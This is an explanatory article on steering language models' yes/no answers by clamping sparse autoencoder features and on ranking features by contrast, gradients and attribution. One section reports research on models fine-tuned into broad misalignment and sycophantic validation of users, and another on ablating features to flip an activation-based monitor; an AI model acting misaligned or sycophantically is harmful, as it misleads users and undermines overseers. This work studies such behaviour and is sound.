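# Steering a model's yes/no decisions by clamping sparse features, and how incoherent output confounds the test

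## Sparse features, clamping and yes/no decisions

Clamping holds one component of a language model's internal state at a chosen strength while the model runs. These components, called features, are entries in a large dictionary that a small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns from the model's internal activity. Researchers clamp a feature and observe how the output changes to find out whether the feature plays a part in a decision, such as whether the model calls a statement true or false. If clamping worked reliably, it could also be used to control such decisions.

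### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The list at a given layer is the model's activation at that point. Researchers call the running total passed from the first layer to the last the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading and writing its value. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

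A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, on which most SAE work rests, a model stores concepts as directions in the space of activations, and it fits in far more directions than there are numbers by letting them overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes how strongly each feature is present:

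fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here wᵢ and aᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. (Gemma Scope, a widely used set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, has a variant that also zeroes anything below a learned threshold.) The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

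Each dᵢ is a feature's decoder direction, the vector that feature adds to the model's state, and b is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for making x̂ close to x and penalises it for using many features at once.

SAE dictionaries vary widely in size. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of features in multiple-choice questions, uses SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on two small Gemma 3 models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. The largest had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

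The reconstruction is never exact, and the difference e = x − x̂ is called the error term. Some of the error arises because the sparsity penalty makes the SAE leave out detail that would require too many features. The form of penalty used on Claude 3 Sonnet also makes the encoder underestimate the strength of the features it does use, which is known as shrinkage. In addition, some of what the model represents has no feature in the dictionary. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21 for the Gemma Scope SAE used to study true/false answers. The error term can therefore be a sizeable part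 of the model's state, so how a tester handles it can affect the result.

### The clamping rule and its relatives

Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, change one feature's value inside the reconstruction, and add the old error back. If the feature's current activation is f, its decoder direction d and the target value c, everything else cancels and the procedure comes down to one line:

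x′ = x + (c − f)d

To clamp a feature, a tester multiplies its decoder direction by the target activation minus the current activation, and adds this correction to the old state x to get the new state x′. The later layers then run as usual on x′. To clamp several features, the tester adds the correction for each one to x.

Because the error term stays in place, a mediocre reconstruction alone does not disturb the model. If c equals f, nothing changes. Some studies use a different method. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares features with individual neurons as stores of factual knowledge, sets the target features to zero, reconstructs the activation and replaces the original with the reconstruction. As described, this method removes the error term along with the features, so part of any change in the model's answer may come from removing the error term.

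Three other interventions resemble clamping, and authors sometimes mix up the names. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, which amounts to clamping it to zero (some researchers use its average value instead). Addition adds a fixed amount of the decoder direction, whatever the feature's current activation. Minimum clamping, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) call it in *AXBENCH*, raises the feature to the target if its activation is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The table shows how many units of d each rule adds to the state for a feature that starts at 0, 3 or 12.

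| Rule | Amount of d added | Start at 0 | Start at 3 | Start at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | 10 − f | +10 | +7 | −2 |
| Ablate (clamp to 0) | −f | 0 | −3 | −12 |
| Add 10 | 10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Clamp to 10 only from below | max(10, f) − f | +10 | +7 | 0 |

When a feature is inactive on a prompt, clamping it to 10 is the same as adding 10, and ablating it does nothing. The operations differ when the feature is already active. A clamp meant to strengthen the feature will weaken it whenever its natural activation exceeds the target, while addition always raises the activation by a fixed amount.

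The evidence is mixed on whether addition or clamping steers better. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the intended concept, Wu and colleagues found that addition averaged 0.165, clamping 0.088 and minimum clamping 0.090. Clamping came closer to addition on the larger of their two Gemma models. Their printed equations also leave out the encoder's bias and threshold. That may only be shorthand, but if the code did the same, an inactive feature would have received a different push from the one in the table. In contrast, *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to repeat Anthropic's best-known demonstration on an open Llama model, found that clamping brought the concept into the text more often than addition did, with no loss of fluency. Both comparisons used open-ended writing, so neither establishes which rule works better for yes/no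 answers.

Where in the text a feature is clamped also matters. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token of every input, so the model was already altered while it read the question. Anthropic's later *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists this as one of its own limitations, because clamping may affect how the model processes the input as well as how it replies.

### The decision margin and the flip

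Yes/no questions suit this kind of test because a single number can summarise the model's leaning. The scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens are called logits, and the decision margin is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other:

m = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

The margin m is positive when "Yes" is more likely than "No" and negative when it is less likely. It is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No", so the two are equally likely at m = 0, and "Yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "No" at m = 1.

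The same answer can exist as several tokens, for example with and without a leading space. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces a model's choice between the answers "2" and "3", pools all the single-token variants of each digit before taking the difference. It also reports the probability of "2" among all possible tokens and its probability when only "2" and "3" count. These two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose an intervention leaves "Yes" with 5% of the probability, "No" with 2% and unrelated tokens with the remaining 93%. The logit margin is +0.9 in favour of "Yes", but the model will almost certainly write something else.

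A flip here is a change from one valid answer to the other under an intervention. Studies count flips differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Tiwari and colleagues count a flip when the sign of logit(True) − logit(False) changes, and check separately whether the output is still one of those two words. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) counts any change in the top-ranked first token of the answer, even if the new token is not the opposing answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) counts flips in the predictions of a separate monitor, which was trained to predict from a model's activations whether an AI agent needs to call a tool. Removing ten features reversed the monitor's prediction in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. This shows that the monitor's prediction can depend on those features, but not whether the agent would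 have acted differently without them.

A constructed example puts the pieces together. A model faces a yes/no question with a margin of −1.0, so its answer is "No". One feature has an activation of 3, and each further unit of it adds 0.2 to the margin. A tester clamps the feature to 10:

change in activation: 10 − 3 = 7

change in margin: 7 × 0.2 = +1.4

new margin: −1.0 + 1.4 = +0.4

The answer changes from "No" to "Yes", and the probability of "Yes" as against "No" rises from 27% to 60%. Any clamp target above 8 would have flipped the answer. Ablating the same feature would have lowered the margin to −1.6 and left the answer at "No", although the feature's influence per unit is the same. On a question with a starting margin of −3.0, clamping to 10 would have moved the margin by the same 1.4 without flipping the answer. A flip rate therefore depends partly on how close the model's decisions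 were before clamping, which is a good reason to report the shift in the margin as well.

The arithmetic assumes that the response is linear, so that the seventh unit has as much effect as the first. In a real model the altered state passes through many more nonlinear layers, and 0.2 is only the slope at the starting point. The approximation can be decent for modest changes. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared a linear estimate of each active feature's effect with the effect of actually ablating it, and the two correlated at about 0.8. But ablation only takes a feature down to zero, a value it has on most text anyway, and a strong clamp goes much further from the starting point. The linear estimate still seems to predict the direction of an effect fairly well for larger steps. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* steered at 2, 5 and 10 standard deviations,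 and in one set of 756 task-feature pairs the linear estimate had the right sign for 753, 739 and 712 respectively. But a decision flips only if the margin moves far enough to cross zero, and getting the sign right doesn't show how far it will move.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers had edited model activations for years before Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, published in May 2024, made clamping widely known. One feature in the largest SAE responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began identifying itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a modified model online for 24 hours. In one example from the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, a user asks how to spend $10 and the model recommends driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

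Other experiments in the paper were closer to decisions. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it claimed that it had. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. They also measured a margin directly, taking the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy" after a sentence in which John says that he wants to be alone. They then ablated the active features one at a time to see which contributed to the difference.

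Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required clamping a feature outside the range it had shown on the SAE's training data. They suspected that this was because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, while the experiment changed only that one feature. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum on that data. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. They also write that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

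Anthropic followed these selected demonstrations in October 2024 with a quantitative test, steering 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and measuring the model's choices on multiple-choice questions. Some effects were large and in the expected direction. Over the usable range of strengths, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and one for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47%. Others were harder to explain. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while the feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 4%. Beyond a certain strength, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell sharply. Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes".

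When clamping features turns a "No" into a "Yes", two questions remain. The first is whether these particular features changed the answer. A feature's label is weak evidence that they did, because an abortion feature can move answers on immigration more than an immigration feature does. If the margin was close to zero, almost any disturbance of similar size might also have changed its sign. The second question is whether the model is still answering. The margin cannot show this, because it is positive or negative even when the model is about to repeat a single token endlessly.

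## How features are ranked for a decision

To find the features that matter to a yes/no answer, researchers first rank them with a score that takes less compute than clamping, then clamp only those near the top. Clamping every feature in turn and measuring how far the decision margin moves would take a separate run of the model for each feature on each question. With 65,000 features and 100 questions, that makes 6.5 million runs, most of them on features that have nothing to do with the decision.

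Many of these scores are differences between one model's activity on two sets of prompts, between two completions of the same prompt, or between two models on the same text.

### Contrastive scores

A contrastive score compares a feature's activity on two sets of texts. The Qwen team describes the simplest version in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its release of SAEs for the Qwen models. A tester collects texts that show some property and texts that don't, and subtracts the feature's averages:

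mean difference = mean(fᵢ on set A) − mean(fᵢ on set B)

For a yes/no decision, set A could hold questions that the model answers with "Yes" and set B questions that it answers with "No". The raw difference favours features with large activations, since a feature that averages 50 can easily drift by 5 for unrelated reasons. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, gives the formula of an earlier method, SDCV, that scales the difference by how much the feature varies within each set:

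variance-scaled difference = |mean on A − mean on B| / (variance on A + variance on B)

A feature with means of 6 and 1 and variances of 4 and 1 scores 1. A weaker but steadier feature, with means of 0.5 and 0.1 and a variance of 0.05 on each set, scores 4. Dividing by the variance rather than the standard deviation makes the score depend on the feature's scale. If all of a feature's activations double, the numerator doubles and the denominator quadruples, so the score halves even though the feature separates the two sets just as well.

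Other scores ignore strength and count how often a feature is active at all. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, compare safety-related prompts with neutral text in this way:

firing-frequency difference = share of A with fᵢ > 0 − share of B with fᵢ > 0

Morise instead uses the two firing rates to calculate how much information a feature's firing gives about which set a text came from. A feature that fires on 0% of set B and 10% of set A has the same difference in frequency as one that fires on 45% and 55%, but it gives about seven times as much information (0.052 bits against 0.007), because any text it fires on must come from set A.

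Two sets of texts usually differ in unintended ways, such as length or topic, and some studies guard against this. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares one pool of texts with two others and averages the two standardised contrasts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looks for features that separate entities a model knows from those it doesn't. It scores each feature separately on sports players, songs, cities and films and keeps the lowest of the four scores, so a feature that separates known from unknown entities only among films ranks low.

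Features can also be ranked by the size of their coefficients in a probe, a small model that predicts a label from the activations. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* fits six kinds of probe and keeps up to 100 features from each. A feature at rank r gets a score of Q/log₂(r + 1), where Q is the probe's quality on validation data, so rank 1 scores Q and rank 3 scores Q/2.

All these scores take little compute, because one run of the model over the texts gives the activations of every feature in the SAE. But they measure only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves this limitation for a broad class of models. In its simplest example, two parts of the model's state always take the same value on natural text, but the output depends on only one of them. The other part predicts the output perfectly,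 yet changing it alone does not affect the output. More natural text would not reveal which part matters, because the two never differ there. In general, when an intervention moves the state in a direction that the data never cover, the data do not determine the size or sign of its effect.

### Gradients and attribution

A gradient score measures influence and ignores activity. It is the slope of the decision margin m as the feature's activation changes:

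gᵢ = ∂m/∂fᵢ = dᵢ · ∇m

Here ∇m lists the slope of the margin with respect to each number in the model's activation. One backward pass, the procedure that training also uses to trace an output back through the network, computes the whole list. Scoring each feature then takes only one dot product of its decoder direction dᵢ with that list. The 0.2 per unit in the earlier constructed example was a gradient score.

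Every feature has a decoder direction, whether or not it is active, so a feature that never fires on the questions can still have a large gradient. Ranking by gradient is therefore useful for finding a feature to switch on, but misleading for explaining why the model gave its answer. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) distinguishes gradients, which pick out features that could produce a completion, from attribution, which picks out the features that did.

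Attribution estimates how much of the margin is due to a feature's present activation. To derive it, hold everything else fixed and write the margin as a function m(f) of one feature's activation. Then choose a baseline b that stands for the feature's absence. The feature's exact contribution is

m(f) − m(b)

Computing m(b) exactly takes a separate run for each feature, which is expensive for the SAEs of about 2 million features that Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the curve as a straight line from its present slope g, avoids these runs:

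m(b) ≈ m(f) + g × (b − f)

Substituting this into the exact contribution gives the attribution score:

m(f) − m(b) ≈ g × (f − b)

With a fixed baseline, one forward and one backward pass are enough to score all the features on a prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) measures the change from setting a feature to its baseline, so its scores have the opposite sign.

The baseline can be zero, the feature's average over a large body of text, or its value on a contrasting prompt. Marks and colleagues, for example, pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and use the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the margin. With a contrasting prompt, the attribution is again a difference between prompts, but now weighted by the gradient, and it requires one more forward pass. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*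 (2024) defends a zero baseline for SAE features because a feature is non-zero only when it moves the activation away from the activation's average. The choice of baseline matters most for features that are always on. A feature that equals 3 on every text has an attribution of 3g if the baseline is zero, but zero attribution if the baseline is its average.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the average. They also simplify the activation by skipping the encoder and projecting the model's state onto the feature's decoder direction. A feature that the encoder would set to zero can therefore still receive a score.

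To score a feature across many prompts, a tester should multiply its activation by its gradient on each prompt, then average the products. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.2 on half the prompts, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of −0.2 on the other half. Its average activation is 2 and its average gradient is 0, so multiplying the averages gives 0 and suggests that the feature contributes nothing. The attributions on the two halves are 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also take absolute values before averaging, so that a feature that pushes towards "Yes" on some prompts and "No" on others doesn't end up with a score near zero.

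Under the same linear approximation, clamping a feature to c changes the margin by an estimated g × (c − f). An inactive feature has zero attribution against a zero baseline, but clamping it can still have a large predicted effect.

### Curvature, saturation and integrated gradients

The straight line is exact only if the slope stays the same all the way from f to b. Otherwise the next term of the expansion gives most of the error, at least for small steps:

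m(f) − m(b) ≈ g × (f − b) − ½ × h × (f − b)²

Here h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the margin responds to a feature as 0.1f² − 0.1f, and the feature's value is 2. The slope there is 0.3, so attribution against zero gives 0.6. The exact contribution is 0.2, so the estimate is too high by 0.4, which equals ½ × 0.2 × 2². This error grows with the square of the distance the feature moves, so the estimate for a clamp that moves it five times as far would have 25 times the error.

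The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, outside the component under study. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that this outside curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component across three families of models, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They add the second-order term to the estimate, which takes one extra backward pass. When the ratio of this term to the first-order estimate is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

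A saturated response causes a different failure. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although the input is responsible for the whole rise. The second-order term doesn't correct this, because the curvature on the plateau is also zero. A feature that has already pushed the model firmly towards "Yes" could be missed in the same way.

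The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is integrated gradients, which replaces the slope at the end point with the average slope along the way from the baseline. In practice, a tester measures the slope at N evenly spaced points:

integrated gradient = (f − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

In the flat example, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. In the curved example, the slope rises from −0.1 to 0.3 and averages 0.1, and multiplying by 2 gives the exact contribution of 0.2.

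For a single feature, this method takes several steps to compute m(f) − m(b), which one ablation run would give directly. It saves work only when many features move from baseline to present value together, because each step then gives slopes for all of them. Marks and colleagues use ten steps and can score features in parallel when they do not depend on one another, such as those in one layer's SAE.

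When several features move together, their scores add up to the total change in the margin, a property called completeness. How the total divides among them depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and rise to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the input that ends at 1. Another established method, which changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders, credits half to each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proofs that single out integrated gradients all fix the path in advance. A feature's high score therefore does not guarantee that ablating it alone would change the margin by that amount.

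Attribution can also miss a feature whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to the margin directly and takes away 0.9 through later layers, for a true total of 0.1. If the linear estimate overstates the later effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues deal with this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes an additional backward pass for every layer. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead corrects the estimates using a small number of real interventions. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and their errors were consistent enough to correct.

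### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution counts only what a feature adds straight to the answer's score. The model's last step compares its final state with one vector per token, u, to obtain the logits. If later layers left a feature's contribution unchanged, its effect on the margin would be

fᵢ × dᵢ · (u_Yes − u_No)

The dot product measures how much better the decoder direction aligns with "Yes" than with "No". A feature with activation 2 whose direction scores 0.3 with "Yes" and 0.1 with "No" contributes 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. The alignment depends only on the model's and the SAE's weights, so a tester computes it once, and each new prompt needs only a forward pass. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses the same projection, known as the logit lens, to list the tokens a feature promotes. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* uses direct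 logit attribution to narrow its candidates to 55 features in one pool and 22 in another.

The score leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature. A middle-layer feature that marks a statement as false may not be particularly aligned with the word "No", because later layers have not yet turned that mark into an answer. The score also leaves out the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state before the comparison with u.

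### Differences between completions and between models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a model repeatedly on the same prompt and pair a completion that shows the behaviour of interest with one that does not. In one case study, they had 35 such pairs from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They compute each feature's attribution for both completions, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over the pairs. The subtraction tends to cancel whatever the two completions have in common. They recommend using completions the model itself has written, since the aim is to explain what it did.

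When the completions are the single tokens "Yes" and "No", this method reduces to attributing the decision margin, which is the difference between the two log-probabilities. This is because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

Model differencing runs two related models on the same text, usually before and after fine-tuning, and subtracts activations:

model difference = mean(fᵢ after fine-tuning) − mean(fᵢ before)

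Ranking features by how much they change between two models requires forward passes through both and one SAE that describes both reasonably well. In earlier work, the OpenAI team used this ranking to shortlist features, then steered with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning can alter a model's tone, format and subject matter along with the decision, and the score does not distinguish between these changes.

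### An example with four different winners

In this constructed example, a tester scores four features of a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changed only D's activation. The tester computes attribution on the yes-prompts with a baseline of zero. The last column gives the estimated change in the margin from clamping each feature to 10 on those prompts.

| Feature | Activation on yes-prompts | Activation on no-prompts | Mean difference | Gradient | Attribution | Model difference | Clamp to 10 |
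|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | **5** | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 | +0.04 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 | **+5.0** |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0 | +2.4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 0 |

Feature A predicts well which prompts lead to "Yes" but has almost no influence on the answer. B has the most influence per unit, but it is never active, so it contributes nothing. C is moderately active and moderately influential, and it contributes more to the present margin than any other feature. D appeared during fine-tuning and seems to have no effect on this decision.

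C is the best starting point for a tester who wants to explain the model's current answers, and B is the best for one who wants to push the margin upwards. The estimate of +5.0 for B is the least certain number in the table, because it extends a slope measured at 0 to 10. D's zero is also uncertain, because D could be irrelevant or its effect could have reached a plateau. Ablating D would distinguish the two. If A, C and D are active on every prompt, the firing-frequency difference is zero for all four features, so it would not help here.

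### Amplifying a feature once

Some scores replace the estimate with a small experiment. The output score of Arad and colleagues starts from the neutral prompt "In my experience," and the 20 tokens that the logit lens links most closely to the feature. They strongly amplify the feature, run the model once and find the highest-ranked of those tokens. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they compute

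P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. On a neutral prompt, P without amplification is close to zero, so one run per feature is enough. If amplification makes one of the feature's 20 logit-lens tokens the most likely output, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. A feature that affects a decision without promoting its own logit-lens tokens can score near zero.

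Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, drop the list of expected tokens and measure how far amplification changes the shape of the output distribution. They take the k most likely tokens and average their negative log-probabilities:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)/k

Wang and colleagues score each feature by Δ Token Confidence, which is C with the feature amplified minus C without amplification, and rank features by the score's absolute size. This takes one ordinary run and one amplified run per feature. They interpret a lower C as greater confidence, but this can fail when k is more than 1. With k = 2, an even split between "Yes" and "No" gives a C of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.31. Ranking by absolute size avoids the problem of sign but doesn't show which answer gained.

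The most direct way to score a feature for a yes/no decision is to clamp it on the actual questions and measure the change in the margin. This needs no approximation, but it again takes one run per feature and question, so researchers usually apply direct tests to a shortlist. Khan and colleagues take the 300 features with the highest contrast and discard any whose clamping shifts the output distribution by less than 0.01. Kramár and colleagues test candidates in order of attribution, using a real intervention for each. Tiwari and colleagues build one of their sets from features that rank high both by probe and by gradient. Checking a shortlist removes features that don't work, but it can't recover those that the first score missed. In the example above, a shortlist based on contrast would leave out B, the feature with the largest predicted effect under a clamp.

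## Which rankings find features that change the output

A ranking is useful for clamping only if its top features change what the model does. Several studies have tested this by taking the top features from two or more rankings, steering or ablating them, and comparing the effects. Most measured something other than a yes/no answer, such as a grade for free text or the log-probability of a correct word, so their results apply to yes/no decisions only indirectly.

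### Attribution against model differencing

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI compared attribution with model differencing. Their first case study used the model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They took the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the misaligned and acceptable completions in the 35 pairs. They took another 100 by model differencing against a well-behaved model.

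They then steered with one feature at a time, against it in the misaligned model to see whether behaviour improved, and towards it in the well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions against a rubric. They also steered with random features to get a reference range for the change that an arbitrary feature produces.

The attribution set contained more features that could change behaviour, in both directions, and the average change was larger. The second case study used a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of completions, the attribution set again had more of these features and a larger average change.

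This is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist of features than model differencing, but the comparison favoured attribution. The attribution ranking used examples of the behaviour that the grader later scored, while model differencing used only the differences between two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the result unsurprising for much the same reason, and they expect model differencing to do even worse after broader fine-tuning.

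The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Of all the features tested, it also did the most to make the well-behaved model worse, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activates most strongly on heated political argument and promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the steered completions as provocative and incendiary. A feature like this can have a large effect on graded free text by changing the tone. On a yes/no question, it might change the tone of the explanation but not the answer.

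### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Arad and colleagues distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that put it into the output. Their input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among its 20 logit-lens tokens. They computed the input and output scores for 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 features in all.

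Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and features in between tended to score low on both. One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing "primary school". Steering with a layer 22 feature that had an output score of 0.81 made the model mention hair in otherwise fluent sentences.

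Arad and colleagues tested the output score as a filter by counting how many of a feature's 20 logit-lens tokens appeared in 20 tokens of steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Layer depth explains part of the increase, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 without the filter. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of logit-lens tokens.

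The AxBench benchmark gives a more independent check, because a language model judges the steered text. When Arad and colleagues ran both the unfiltered and filtered features, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a 1.9-fold improvement, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a 1.2-fold improvement. The headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered features with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published for the same layers, 0.191 and 0.140. The rest of that gain comes from differences between the two runs of the benchmark, such as the instructions sampled.

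Wang and colleagues tested their token-confidence criterion against the output score. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and steered with features chosen in three ways. They scored the steering on the AxBench scale.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
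| Large change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Ranking features by token confidence worked best on all three models. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in their table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. They divided the features into tiers by the size of the change, tried steering with each tier, and kept the best one for each SAE. Because they chose tiers by their steering results, token confidence may look better than it would on new concepts.

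A good explanation of when a feature is active is less useful than either criterion. Wang and colleagues scored each SAE by how well a language model could predict its features' activity from written descriptions. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between this score and steering performance was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from feature selection (a correlation of −0.069).

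### The size and sign of the effect

To test a yes/no decision, we need to know the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) tested two ways of predicting this effect on four models, using eleven short tasks such as naming capitals, simple arithmetic and antonyms. The paper compared each prediction with the actual change in the correct answer's log-probability when a single feature was ablated. One prediction came from the gradient on each prompt, and the other from a linear probe fitted to predict that log-probability from the feature's activation.

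| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign | Probe predicted almost no change where the gradient predicted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The sign of the gradient prediction was therefore wrong in 3% to 9% of cases. The probe did worse than chance, partly because of how predictions were scored. A prediction of exactly zero counted as a wrong sign, and the probe used only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation applied to every token after the first. If a feature was active earlier in the prompt but not at the last token, the probe predicted no effect, regardless of the feature's actual effect. This may not fully explain the poor result, because such misses were rare on Llama and the probe still had the right sign only 35% of the time. But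 the Llama figures are based on only 23 feature-task pairs.

The probe's estimates of effect size were even less accurate. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically more than 100 times the measured effect of a small steering step.

These errors affect which features a tester would choose. The study started from candidates selected by FDFI, a statistical measure that accounts for overlap between features when estimating how important each one is for predicting the output. It then checked, across 28 combinations of model and task, how often each score ranked the candidate with the largest steering effect first. Attribution did so in 16 combinations, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. In this test, the steering step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation.

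Each ranking was also used to choose up to ten features per task, which were then ablated on prompts not used to choose them. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by mean difference in most combinations. The results for FDFI were closer to those for attribution. Attribution's features had larger effects than FDFI's on three of the models, by 0.2 to 1.4 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, but smaller effects on Gemma 2 2B, by 0.2.

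For example, Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. The authors picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Attribution's advantage shrinks at high clamping strengths. At five times a feature's maximum activation, the measured effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. A gradient measured at the starting point would therefore poorly predict the effects of clamps as strong as those used on Claude 3 Sonnet.

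Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) got much weaker results for attribution in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate an input's average effect over all the orders in which one could add the inputs. The study used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. It measured a decision margin, the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

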